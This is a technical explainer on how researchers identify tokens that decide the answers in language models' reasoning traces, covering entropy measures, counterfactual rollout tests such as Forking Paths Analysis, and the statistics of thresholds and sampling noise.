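Another way to check which tokens have high entropy is to first classify tokens by their function. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for phrases that organize a solution, such as "let's try a different approach". They collected sequences of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted tokens in these phrases as planning tokens and all others as execution tokens.

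More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but planning tokens made up less than 10% of that group. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the other high-entropy tokens reflect variation in phrasing or calculation that doesn't change the overall line of reasoning.

This imbalance arises partly because planning tokens are rare. The two figures together imply that they make up less than 6% of the text, so even if all of them had high entropy, they would fill at most a fifth of the top 30%. High entropy raises the chance that a token is a planning token by a factor of at least 1.7, but it is a poor way to select them, since more than nine in ten of the selected tokens are something else.

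A planning phrase may not affect the final answer either. The method identifies phrases that recur across many solutions, and a habitual "let's see if" can recur without changing anything. Execution tokens include every digit, so the "7" at position B is one of them.

Training experiments don't settle whether the planning label or the high-entropy label is more useful. When Wang, Xu and colleagues gave planning tokens 20% extra credit during reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on AIME 2024 rose from 24.9% to 31.0%. In a separate experiment, rewarding entropy at every token made Qwen2.5-7B-Base less predictable but lowered its average score on six tests from 38.5% to 34.5%. But *STRIDE* (Zhao, Dou and colleagues, 2026) later compared the planning method with training on high-entropy tokens alone, using three other combinations of model and training data. The high-entropy method scored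 slightly higher, by at most 0.7 points each time.

### More certain does not mean more correct

A token can reveal a lot about the final answer without making that answer more likely to be correct. At position B, the uncertainty about success is 0.54 nats before the model writes the digit. If it writes "7", the uncertainty falls to 0.20 nats because failure is now almost certain.

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that a fall in answer entropy need not make the correct answer more probable, even on average. Entropy tracks progress only if the correct answer becomes more probable, on average, across the steps that reduce answer entropy. They call this condition the stepwise informativeness assumption.

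The link between falling answer entropy and a growing chance of the right answer depends on the model. In tests of sixteen open-weight models on four sets of questions, there was no reliable link in base models. The link was generally stronger in models trained further on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning, but it could weaken again when the problems were too hard for the model. A method that treats growing certainty as progress may therefore work well on easy problems and fail on hard ones, where developers need it most.

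### Entropy after an error

High entropy can also result from a mistake the model has already made. Xie and colleagues sampled eight solutions from Qwen3-8B-Base for each of 60 AIME problems. They kept the problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. Two AI models proposed the location of the first real error in each incorrect solution, and a person checked it. The researchers then aligned the two solutions in each pair at that error.

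The incorrect and correct solutions had similar entropy until the error, after which the entropy of the incorrect solutions rose and stayed higher. In one example, a solution introduced a variable with no basis in the problem, and the model remained uncertain from then on. If this pattern is typical, a search for the most uncertain tokens in a failed solution will tend to find tokens that come after the mistake, too late to have caused the failure. Those tokens may still determine which wrong answer the model gives, so they can change the outcome distribution even though the success probability cannot fall any further.

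The sample is small because only 8 of the 60 problems met the conditions, and the 91 pairs are far from independent because they reuse the same 64 solutions. When Zhao and colleagues compared whole solutions, they instead found that the entropy distributions of correct and incorrect ones largely overlapped, with much the same peaks. The findings are compatible, because pooling all of a solution's tokens into one distribution can hide a rise that begins partway through. The overlap also fits the modest 72% success rate that Shen and colleagues reported when they used entropy to tell wrong solutions from correct ones.

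Xie and colleagues applied their findings in a training method that penalizes confident tokens more than uncertain ones in failed solutions. On its own, this rule lowered the AIME 2024 score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 29.1% to 27.7%. Combined with extra credit for uncertain tokens in successful solutions, it raised the score to 30.3%, and a further correction to the updates brought it to 34.3%. The score rose only when the rule was combined with other changes, so the gain is weak evidence that confident tokens caused the failures.

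### Does entropy show which text the answer needs?

Some researchers use entropy to shorten chains of thought, on the theory that it shows which parts the reasoning depends on. They disagree about whether to keep the uncertain parts or the predictable ones. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* tested both policies against random selection, a comparison that most earlier work had left out. The study kept only part of each finished chain of thought from six models and had the model answer immediately from what was left.

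Entropy was no better than chance at selecting which whole sentences to keep. On AIME 2025 and a set of logic puzzles, keeping the highest-entropy sentences did worse than keeping random ones in all twelve combinations of model and test. Keeping the lowest-entropy sentences did worse than keeping random ones in ten of the twelve, and only slightly better in the other two.

When the researchers selected single tokens, keeping predictable ones often beat random selection on mathematics problems but had no advantage on other subjects. They attributed the advantage in mathematics to digits, which tend to have low entropy and contain much of the content of a calculation. To separate a token's importance from the difficulty of reading disconnected fragments, they ran a second version in which each remaining token kept the internal activations it had produced in the full text. The table shows how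 much of the text each policy needed to reach 90% of the original accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models.

| Tokens kept first | Fragments only | With original internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | not reached | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, without numbers | not reached | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

Without the numbers, predictable tokens were much worse than random ones. Entropy had worked only as an indirect way of finding digits.

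Papamichalis and Ruane found in their own compression experiment that deleting the final boxed answer is not enough for tests of this kind, because models often state the answer in plain words before boxing it. The last quarter of a solution gave an accuracy of 70.6%, against 75.5% for the whole, but 79% of those endings still contained the correct answer. After the researchers removed every restatement and the final sentence, the accuracy of the whole text fell to 41.2%. A random unbroken block of half the tokens then gave 40.5%, while choosing half the tokens by how surprising their content was gave only 12.0%. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* did not remove restated answers, so some of the advantage of numbers may come from copying the answer.

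Even a perfect compression test would measure which tokens the model needs to keep, and these can differ from the tokens that decide the answer. Once a model has written "12 × 13 =", the digits 156 are almost certain to follow. Given the earlier text, they add no information about the answer, and resampling them would change nothing. But if compression removes the earlier text, those digits may be all that is left of the calculation, and the model can't answer without them.

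## How does a counterfactual rollout test work?

A counterfactual rollout test keeps the text before a token fixed, changes or resamples that token, and has the model write the rest many times. Comparing the final answers shows how much they depend on that token. Bigelow and colleagues posted a detailed version, Forking Paths Analysis, in December 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Forking Paths Analysis tests whether a model's final answer could have changed if the model had written one different but likely token.

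### From one trace to thousands of continuations

Bigelow and colleagues first produced a base trace by giving GPT-3.5 a question, telling it to think step by step, and generating its answer with greedy decoding. At every position, they recorded the most probable next tokens and their probabilities.

At each position in the trace, they then listed every candidate token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten candidates. They added each candidate to the prefix in turn and sampled 30 continuations through to a final answer. A 200-token trace with an average of 1.5 candidates per position would need 9,000 continuations, and in practice one trace took about a million tokens.

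A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then extracted the final answer from each continuation, and a short program put the answers into a standard form so that "1" and "1.0" counted as the same number. Answers outside the six most common went into a category called "Other". When answers were free-form, two wordings of the same answer sometimes counted as different outcomes.

The 5% cutoff keeps absurd words like "coconut" out of the test, but it also limits where the test can find a fork. If the top token has a probability above 95%, no alternative reaches 5%, so the test has nothing to compare. Any position with an eligible alternative has a token entropy of at least 0.20 nats, the entropy of a 95/5 split. The test therefore skips the positions with the lowest entropy, even though it never calculates entropy. It would miss rare slips like those in the earlier example of a 500-step calculation.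 Yang and colleagues later used a cutoff of 1%, which lowers the minimum to 0.06 nats.

### The outcome distributions

Let R(a, c) be 1 if continuation c ends in answer a, and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome distribution after candidate token v is then

O(a | x + v) = Σ p(c | x + v) · R(a, c)

where the sum runs over all possible continuations c. The outcome distribution before the token is the weighted average over the candidates:

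O(a | x) = Σ p(v | x) · O(a | x + v)

If a is the correct answer, this is the earlier formula for the success probability S(x). There are too many possible continuations to list, so the test estimates O(a | x + v) as the share of the 30 samples that end in a. The weights p(v | x) need no sampling because the model already computes them.

At position B in the worked example, the model writes "3" with probability 0.9 and "7" with probability 0.1. Suppose the correct answer is 25, and most runs with the "7" end in 22.

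| Prefix | Ends in 25 | Ends in 22 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "3" | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| After "7" | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Before the digit (weighted average) | 77% | 12.5% | 10.5% |

The original method may count each continuation's probability twice. Bigelow and colleagues write that they weighted each sampled continuation by its probability, but probable continuations already turn up more often in a random sample. If there are only two possible continuations, one ending in 25 with probability 80% and one ending in 22 with probability 20%, the extra weighting turns 80/20 into about 94/6. The effect could be much worse for long texts, whose probabilities can differ by factors of thousands, because one continuation could then outweigh the other 29 in the sample. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same method, avoids the problem by modeling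 the answers after each candidate as plain counts.

### Resampling and substitution

The same rollouts can be used for two tests. A resampling test compares rollouts from just before a token in the base trace with rollouts from just after it, to measure how much that token changed the outcome. A substitution test measures how different the outcome would be with another token in its place.

For a base trace with the "3", the resampling test gives the 8-point rise at position B, and the substitution test gives the 80-point gap. With only two candidates, the earlier formula for the shift in success probability reduces to the substitution difference times 1 − p, where p is the probability of the token in the base trace. A rare alternative can therefore produce a large substitution difference but only a small resampling shift. If the "7" had a probability of 5% instead of 10%, with everything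 else unchanged, the substitution difference would still be 80 points but the resampling shift would be only 4.

The resampling result also depends on which token the base trace happens to contain, and an improbable token can produce a large shift. The blog post *Token-Level Forking Paths in Reasoning Traces* reports a medical question on which a reasoning model's success rate rose from about 30% to about 80% when it recalled where a structure lay in relation to a muscle. The first word of the recalled location, "anterior", had a probability of only 14%. If that word caused the whole rise, the other candidates must have led to success about 22% of the time on average.

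A resampling test can miss a decision when there are three or more candidate tokens. Suppose the token in the base trace has a probability of 0.5 and leads to success 50% of the time. Two alternatives have a probability of 0.25 each, and one leads to success 90% of the time and the other 10%. The success probability is 50% both before and after the base token, so the resampling shift is zero, although either alternative would have changed the success probability by 40 points.

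The choice of test depends on the purpose. The resampling shift is better for explaining how one trace arrived at its answer, because it describes what happened in that trace. Researchers need substitution to find places where a different choice would have helped. To explain why a model's runs end in different answers, they need to know both how much an alternative token changes the outcome and how likely the model is to write it, since a token that usually leads to a wrong answer accounts for few failures if the model almost never writes it.

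Ko and colleagues used resampling to check that their cliff tokens led to failure. They took incorrect traces with at least one cliff token and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first one. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of single attempts succeeded from just before the token and 23% from just after it. The new continuations were separate from those used to find the cliff tokens, which matters because some of the largest drops in a noisy series are partly luck.

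### Finding sudden changes

Forking Paths Analysis produces one outcome distribution per position, and a person could plot them and look for jumps. To do this automatically, Bigelow and colleagues first reduced each distribution to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the trace:

y(t) = √( Σ (O_t(a) − O_0(a))² )

Here O_t is the outcome distribution at position t, and the sum runs over the answers. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and √2 (about 1.41) if each puts all its weight on a different answer.

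Bigelow and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that divides the series into straight-line segments, each with its own level and slope. The slopes account for slow drift, so a break between segments, called a change point, marks a sudden jump. The model gives a probability for each number of change points and for a change point at each position. They counted a trace as having a change point if at least one was more than nine times as probable as none.

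Change-point detection works like a resampling test, because the series follows the tokens in the base trace. At position B, the outcome distribution moves a distance of 0.99 if the trace contains the "7", but only 0.11 if it contains the "3". The method would probably flag B in the first trace and miss it in the second.

Reducing a distribution to one distance also loses information. If three possible answers start out equally likely, and a trace settles on the first and then switches completely to the second, its distance from the starting distribution is the same before and after the switch. The series would be flat there and wouldn't show that the answer had changed.

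### Adding up the risk of a different token

In the second analysis, Bigelow and colleagues replaced the token at each position in the base trace with every alternative token. They then compared the distribution of outcomes after each replacement with the distribution after the original token. If the distance between the two exceeded a threshold, usually 0.6, they counted the alternative as changing the outcome. When there are only two possible answers, a distance of 0.6 means that each answer's probability shifts by about 42 percentage points.

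The hazard h(t) is the total probability of the outcome-changing alternatives at position t. In a trace with the "3", position B has a hazard of 0.1, because the distributions after "3" and "7" are 1.10 apart. Survival is the chance of getting through the whole trace without drawing any such alternative:

survival = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

where T is the last position. A trace with 20 positions like B would have a survival of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Low survival doesn't necessarily mean that the model is likely to fail, because an outcome-changing token can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

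The paper instead gives the formula as one minus the product of the hazards, which appears to be a mistake. With that formula, a single position with zero hazard would make survival exactly 1 from then on, and most traces contain many such positions. The much lower figures in the paper presumably come from the standard formula above.

### What happened with GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues ran both analyses on GPT-3.5, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The model is many generations old and was never trained to write long chains of thought, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

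| Task | What the model had to do | Traces with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Work out whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice math word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Math word problems without choices | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
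| HotpotQA | Trivia questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a short story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

With so few questions per task, small differences mean little. The gap between AQuA and GSM8k amounts to a single trace.

The high figure for LastLetter should be read with care because in many of these traces, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model began to write the final answer, and then settled at once. The tokens at such a change point decide the answer only because they state it. Change points in GSM8k and HotpotQA mostly came in the middle of the trace, where they are more informative. In StoryCloze, the outcome distribution often shifted gradually from one ending to the other.

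The two results for CoinFlip are hard to reconcile. Bigelow and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as certain of its answer from the beginning in most of these traces, but they report an average survival of 0.20. If 98% of runs end in the same answer, an alternative token with a probability of 5% can lead to a different answer in at most 40% of its own runs, because 5% of 40% is the entire remaining 2%. The largest possible distance is then 0.57, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so survival should be 1. Weighting the continuations by their probability could produce this kind of error, but the cause may be something else.

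Across all the tasks, the number of change points in a trace did not correlate with survival. Bigelow and colleagues concluded that the two analyses identify different forking tokens, by which they mean tokens that change the outcome. That is plausible, because the change-point analysis follows the tokens the model wrote and the survival analysis covers the alternatives. But errors in the survival figures could also hide a real correlation.

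### Three forks

The individual examples are more convincing than the averages. In one HotpotQA trace, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Through the first 33 tokens, continuations most often ended in Robin Tunney, the correct answer. The 34th token was "Mia", and almost all continuations from there ended in Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Forcing "Robin" in place of "Mia" led to completely different answers.

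A little later the same trace wrongly placed Mia Sara in a film, but this error had little effect because the outcome was already settled. The example also shows that greedy decoding doesn't always lead to the most probable answer.

In a physics question from MMLU, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer, but then stated the result as 9.8 m/s², the familiar value for gravity on Earth. The digit "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. As soon as the model wrote 9.8, the outcome distribution concentrated on the wrong answer.

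The third fork, which Bigelow and colleagues report in a word problem about electricity, is at a punctuation mark. After the model wrote "weekly consumption", the most common final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening parenthesis and $504 if it was "by". The first amount is seven times the second, so the runs may have differed in whether they multiplied by the days of the week. Success probability would not capture this switch, because the correct answer is 21 and both amounts are wrong.

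Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks at such unlikely places may mean the model doesn't plan its answer before it writes. If the choice between a parenthesis and "by" is random and changes which answer is most likely, the answer cannot have been fixed before the draw. But this applies only to traces that contain such forks. On easier questions, the answer may well be fixed in advance.

### Which later models have researchers tested?

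Several groups have since run rollout tests on newer models. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applied Forking Paths Analysis to a small Llama model. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked outcome distributions in many more models, without forcing any alternative tokens.

| Study | Models | Type of rollouts | Positions tested |
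|---|---|---|---|
| Zur and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B Instruct | After each likely candidate | Every token |
| Ko and colleagues | Seven Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models | Resampling | Every token |
| Bigelow and colleagues, *Forking Fast* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | After each likely candidate | Every token |
| Bigelow and colleagues, *Forking Fast* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | After each likely candidate | Every sentence |
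| Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues | Sixteen open-weight models | Resampling | Selected prefixes |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | After each likely candidate | One token per trace |
| *Token-Level Forking Paths in Reasoning Traces* | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking | Resampling | Every token in short stretches |

All of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A substitution test needs the probabilities of the candidate tokens and a way to make the model continue from a chosen prefix, so outsiders can't run it on a model whose developer withholds either one.

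There is less evidence about long reasoning than the table might suggest. Ko and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with thinking mode turned off. Yang and colleagues studied long chains of thought, but at only one position in each. The blog post examined a thinking model's output token by token, but used only 20 rollouts per position and presented three hand-picked examples.

Forks also appear in newer models. In one problem that Zur and colleagues studied, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the percentage profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost correctly, but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss". At that word, the outcome distribution shifted from a 3% profit to a 3% loss.

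Zur and colleagues also tried to steer the model toward the correct answer by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it wrote. This worked fairly often before the word "loss" and almost never after it. The result comes from a single trace, but it supports the rollout test with a different kind of intervention.

More rollouts also make the forks easier to see. For two questions, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow et al.) drew 1,000 continuations per candidate instead of 30. Most of the small fluctuations disappeared, but a few sharp changes remained.

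A model can recover after a fork lowers its chance of success. Ko and colleagues describe a Qwen3-4B trace in which the success probability fell from 69% to 34% at one token and later from 44% to 16% at another. The model then wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic, and the probability rose to 80%. About a third of the 358 traces with at least one cliff token still reached the correct answer.

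Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sort traces by how the leading answer changes. In some failures the correct answer never leads, while in others, which they call escapes, it leads at first and is then overtaken. Models with similar accuracy differed considerably in how often each kind of failure occurred. Answer entropy can't always separate these cases, because it stays the same when the split between two answers goes from 80/20 to 20/80.

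Yang and colleagues substituted candidate tokens at a sample of uncertain positions in Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning traces. The average gap in success rate between the best and worst candidates stayed at roughly 6 to 8 percentage points throughout the first 8,000 tokens, so late choices at these positions affected success about as much as early ones.

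## How large must a change be before it counts?

A decision token substantially changes the outcome distribution, but the mathematics doesn't determine how large a change counts as substantial, so researchers have to choose a minimum. Sampling noise limits how low they can set it. With 64 rollouts per position, a token that has no effect can easily appear to lower the success probability by 10 points.

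### How much noise do rollouts leave?

If the true success probability at a prefix is p, an estimate from N rollouts has a standard error of

SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

About two thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% fall within two. With p = 0.5 and N = 64, the standard error is √(0.25 / 64) = 0.0625, so a typical estimate is off by about 6 percentage points. The standard error shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, and at p = 0.9 it is under 4 points.

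A resampling test subtracts one estimate from another, and both contain errors. The difference has a standard error of

SE_diff = √( p₁(1 − p₁) / N + p₂(1 − p₂) / N )

where p₁ and p₂ are the success probabilities before and after the token. If both are near 0.5, this is about 1.4 times the error of a single estimate. The table shows what that means for sample sizes in actual use. The last column gives the number of false falls of more than 10 points in 1,000 positions where the success probability stays at 0.5.

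| Rollouts | Used by | Error of one estimate | Error of a difference | False falls per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Bigelow and colleagues, original study | 9.1 points | 12.9 points | 180 |
| 64 | Lin and colleagues, Ko and colleagues | 6.3 points | 8.8 points | 125 |
| 128 | Yang and colleagues | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 60 |
| 200 | Bigelow and colleagues, *Forking Fast* | 3.5 points | 5.0 points | 20 |
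| 1,000 | Bigelow and colleagues, *Forking Fast* (two questions) | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | almost none |

Halving the noise takes four times as many rollouts, so precision soon becomes expensive.

### Is the jitter between positions real?

A plot of success probability against position looks jagged when each point comes from a few dozen rollouts. Either many tokens really do push the answer back and forth, or the jaggedness is noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues investigated this with the two questions for which they had 1,000 continuations per candidate. They split the continuations into separate groups of equal size and compared the groups' outcome distributions at each position. Their measure was the total variation distance:

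TVD = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

P and Q are the two distributions, and the sum runs over the answers. With only two possible answers, the distance equals the change in the probability of either one.

Any difference between groups of continuations sampled from the same position must be noise. Sampling theory predicts that this difference shrinks inversely with the square root of the group size, which is a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −0.49, and the differences were within 2% of those in a simulation of pure sampling noise. On a larger set of 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations per candidate, the slopes were between −0.46 and −0.49.

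This agreement alone doesn't show that neighboring positions have the same outcome distribution, because independent samples from any fixed distribution would behave this way. The better evidence is that only a few sharp breaks remained at 1,000 continuations. If many tokens really shifted the likely answer back and forth, the jaggedness would have persisted at any sample size, so most of it in the smaller samples was noise.

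A smooth curve can still drift, so the result doesn't rule out many small effects that add up. The evidence at 1,000 continuations also comes from only two questions. Even in the larger set, continuations were at most 400 tokens long for the Llama model and 1,536 for the DeepSeek model, which is short for a reasoning model.

### Which thresholds do researchers use?

| Who | What counts | What the rule misses |
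|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | No success in 64 rollouts, then under 5% at every later token | Falls that stop short of zero |
| The developers of phi-4 | A change in success probability of at least 0.2 | Any fall that starts below 0.2 |
| Ko and colleagues | A fall of more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors | Rises, falls that start below 0.18, and most falls under 20 points |
| Bigelow and colleagues, change points | A break in the series is over nine times as probable as no break | Effects of tokens that the base trace doesn't contain |
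| Bigelow and colleagues, substitution | Outcome distributions more than 0.6 apart | Falls that scatter over many wrong answers |

#### Zero successes

Lin and colleagues' rule for critical tokens requires zero successes, but a success probability can be above zero without producing a success in 64 attempts. *REIN* (2026), a paper on training models to recognize when their answers are unreliable, gives the upper limit. After K failures in a row, one can be 95% confident that

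p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

For K = 64, the limit is 4.6%. When rollouts from the start of a question all fail, further rollouts tend to succeed less often than this limit suggests. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) reports that 19% of the questions with no success in 8 rollouts had one by the 16th. Only 0.4% had their first success between the 16th and the 24th, and none did between the 24th and the 32nd. But the limit matters more within a failing trace, where the success probability may be low before it reaches zero.

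Finding no successes after a token also doesn't show that the token caused a drop. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) uses an exact test for a similar problem, comparing a model's successes on the same question before and after training. Suppose two equally large samples contain c successes in total. If the success probability hasn't changed, each success is about equally likely to be in either sample, so the chance that all of them are in the earlier one is roughly (½)^c. That is 25% for two successes and 3% for five, so a drop from 2 successes in 64 to none is little evidence of an effect, while a drop from 5 to none is fairly good evidence. Lin and colleagues' rule doesn't require any minimum drop.

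The condition on later tokens tends to push the critical token toward the end of the trace. Every later position must have at most 3 successes in 64 rollouts to keep its estimated success rate under 5%. If the true success probability stays at 2%, each position has a 4% chance of having more than 3 successes. Over 100 positions, at least one almost certainly will, which rules out every token before it.

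Ko and colleagues found evidence of this delay when they applied both rules to the same wrong traces. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, new rollouts from just before the critical token succeeded 11.5% of the time on average. Rollouts from just before the first cliff token averaged 43.4%, even though that average counted traces with no cliff token as zero. The success rate was higher from before the cliff token in 18 of 19 comparisons.

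Almost every wrong trace must eventually meet the rule for a critical token, because hardly any continuation can be correct once the trace has stated its wrong answer. Lin and colleagues found a critical token in 199 of the 200 wrong traces they examined, which they nevertheless took as showing that such tokens exist.

#### A fixed gap

The search for training pairs for phi-4 used a fixed gap of 0.2. Whether this is strict enough depends on the number of rollouts. The developers' published example used 529 rollouts per token, so a gap of 0.2 was about 6.5 standard errors of the difference between two estimates, far more than noise would produce. With 64 rollouts, the same gap would be only 2.3 standard errors. Near p = 0.5, noise would then produce about 14 false drops of at least 0.2 per 1,000 positions, and as many false rises.

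Noise also complicates the results of *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used 128 rollouts per prefix. The paper reports that only 15% to 45% of correct solutions to AIME problems, depending on the model, made steady progress. According to Ko and colleagues, this meant that the success probability never fell by more than 0.1 between consecutive steps. With 128 rollouts and a success probability near 0.5, a step with no effect shows such a fall about 6% of the time, so a solution with 20 such steps would have about a 70% chance of failing the test through noise alone. The true share of solutions that make steady progress is therefore probably higher than reported. Noise can't explain the much larger falls that the paper also describes, which happen when a model follows a promising approach to a dead end.

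#### A gap that allows for noise

Ko and colleagues count a token as a cliff token if the estimated success probability falls by more than

0.1 + 1.645 × SE_diff

The figure 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 95% level, so the rule in effect tests whether the true fall exceeds 10 points. With 64 rollouts, the measured fall must exceed a threshold that varies from 18 to 24 points and is highest when the success probability is near 0.5.

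The minimum of 18 points means no token can qualify when the success probability is below 0.18. This excludes many traces from weak models. For example, 52.5% of Llama-3.2-1B's wrong traces never reached 0.18, so they could not contain a cliff token.

The rule can also miss larger falls. The table gives the approximate chance that the rule detects a true fall centered on 0.5, such as one from 0.6 to 0.4.

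| True fall | Chance of detection with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 10 points | 5% |
| 20 points | 31% |
| 30 points | 75% |
| 40 points | 97% |

The rule therefore misses about two thirds of 20-point falls, although a researcher might well consider a 20-point fall substantial.

The number of cliff tokens also depends heavily on the base threshold, the 0.1 in the formula. Ko and colleagues recounted the cliff tokens in their 1,610 traces with higher values:

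| Base threshold | Fall required | Cliff tokens, all seven models | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 to 24 points | 709 | 124 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 29 to 34 points | 202 | 24 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 40 to 43 points | 120 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 50 to 52 points | 80 | 10 | 16 |

Raising the base threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 removes more than 70% of the cliff tokens. It also reverses some comparisons between models. For example, Qwen3-0.6B has more cliff tokens than Llama-3.2-3B at 0.1 but fewer at 0.2. Ko and colleagues kept 0.1 because 0.2 missed many tokens that clearly triggered failures. That choice is reasonable, but a count of cliff tokens means little without the threshold used to produce it.

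#### Breaks and distances

The change-point analysis by Bigelow and colleagues fits the whole series at once instead of testing each position separately. They describe its nine-to-one requirement as comparable to the usual 5% significance level.

The software rescaled each series before looking for breaks, so it flagged tiny fluctuations as changes in traces where the outcome distribution hardly moved. To correct for this, the researchers tuned its noise setting by hand and added random noise to the series. They also tried three distance measures and kept the one that best matched their judgment of where the changes were. The counts of change points therefore depend partly on their judgment.

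In the reported results, 10 to 20 continuations per candidate gave nearly the same number of change points as 30. But the smaller samples came from the same 30 continuations, so some of the agreement was inevitable.

Noise alone seldom produces a distance of 0.6, the threshold used for substitutions. With two equally likely answers and 30 rollouts per candidate, it would exceed that threshold in about one comparison in 1,000, but the real rate may be much higher if the continuations were weighted by their probability.

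The distance also depends on how the lost probability is spread over the wrong answers. Suppose a token lowers the probability of the correct answer by 50 percentage points. If a single wrong answer gains all 50 points, the distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, which is large enough to count. If five wrong answers gain 10 points each, the distance is √(0.5² + 5 × 0.1²) = 0.55, which is too small.

Total variation distance gives 0.5 either way. Bigelow and colleagues used it in *Forking Fast*, where they counted a fork wherever neighboring distributions differed by more than a threshold of 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. With 200 rollouts and two equally likely answers, noise alone produces a distance above 0.10 at about 40 positions in 1,000, but almost never one above 0.20, so some of the forks found at the lowest threshold may be noise.

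#### Slow declines

None of these rules detects a gradual decline in a trace's chance of success. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked one Qwen3-14B solution paragraph by paragraph. Its success probability fell from 89% to 19%, by about 5 points per paragraph on average, but no single change was large enough to distinguish from noise. Across three models and five sets of mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts before and 16 after each change, they could confirm only 2% to 24% of the changes between neighboring steps.

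They therefore compared each prefix with the start of the solution instead of with the previous step. In their example, they looked for the first point at which the success probability had fallen to 70% of its starting value. This detects the decline reliably, but the step that crosses this threshold may have contributed no more than the ones before it. Such a trace may have no decision token.

### What happens when there are a thousand positions?

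A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one test can be far too high for a whole trace. Under Ko and colleagues' rule, with p near 0.5 and 64 rollouts, the arithmetic is as follows:

- The standard error of a difference is √(2 × 0.25 / 64) = 0.088.
- A token qualifies if the measured fall exceeds about 0.241, which is 0.241 / 0.088 = 2.7 standard errors.
- Noise produces a fall that large about 0.3% of the time.
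- Over 1,000 positions, this gives about 3 false alarms.

With a 0.3% chance of a false alarm at each position, the chance of at least one in 1,000 positions is 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. The false-alarm rate is much lower where the success probability p is near 0 or 1. At p = 0.9, it is well below one per 1,000 positions.

Even a few false alarms per trace would matter because real cliff tokens are rare. Ko and colleagues found 709 in 1,610 traces, fewer than one for every two traces. If each trace had about 150 positions with a success probability near 0.5, noise alone would produce that many. Many traces probably have fewer such positions, but the calculation shows that a statistical margin at each position doesn't guarantee that most of the selected tokens are real.

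The standard remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 tests below 5%, a researcher can test each position at a level of 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. This is the Bonferroni correction. It raises the bar for a simple test of whether there was any fall from 1.645 to 3.89 standard errors, and so requires more rollouts. The number needed per position is

N = (z_α + z_β)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

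Here z_α is the bar in standard errors, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 0.55 to 0.45, a single test needs

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.495 / 0.1² ≈ 300 rollouts

and a test corrected for 1,000 positions needs

(3.89 + 0.84)² × 0.495 / 0.1² ≈ 1,100 rollouts.

Larger falls are much easier to detect:

| True fall | Rollouts for one test | Rollouts when testing 1,000 positions |
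|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.45 | 300 | 1,100 |
| 0.60 to 0.40 | 75 | 270 |
| 0.70 to 0.30 | 16 | 60 |

The usual 64 rollouts are therefore enough to search a long trace for 40-point falls, but far too few for 10-point falls. Xiong and colleagues calculate that detecting a 5-point change takes about 1,600 rollouts at each end, even for a single comparison. Their figure is for a two-sided test, which detects rises as well as falls.

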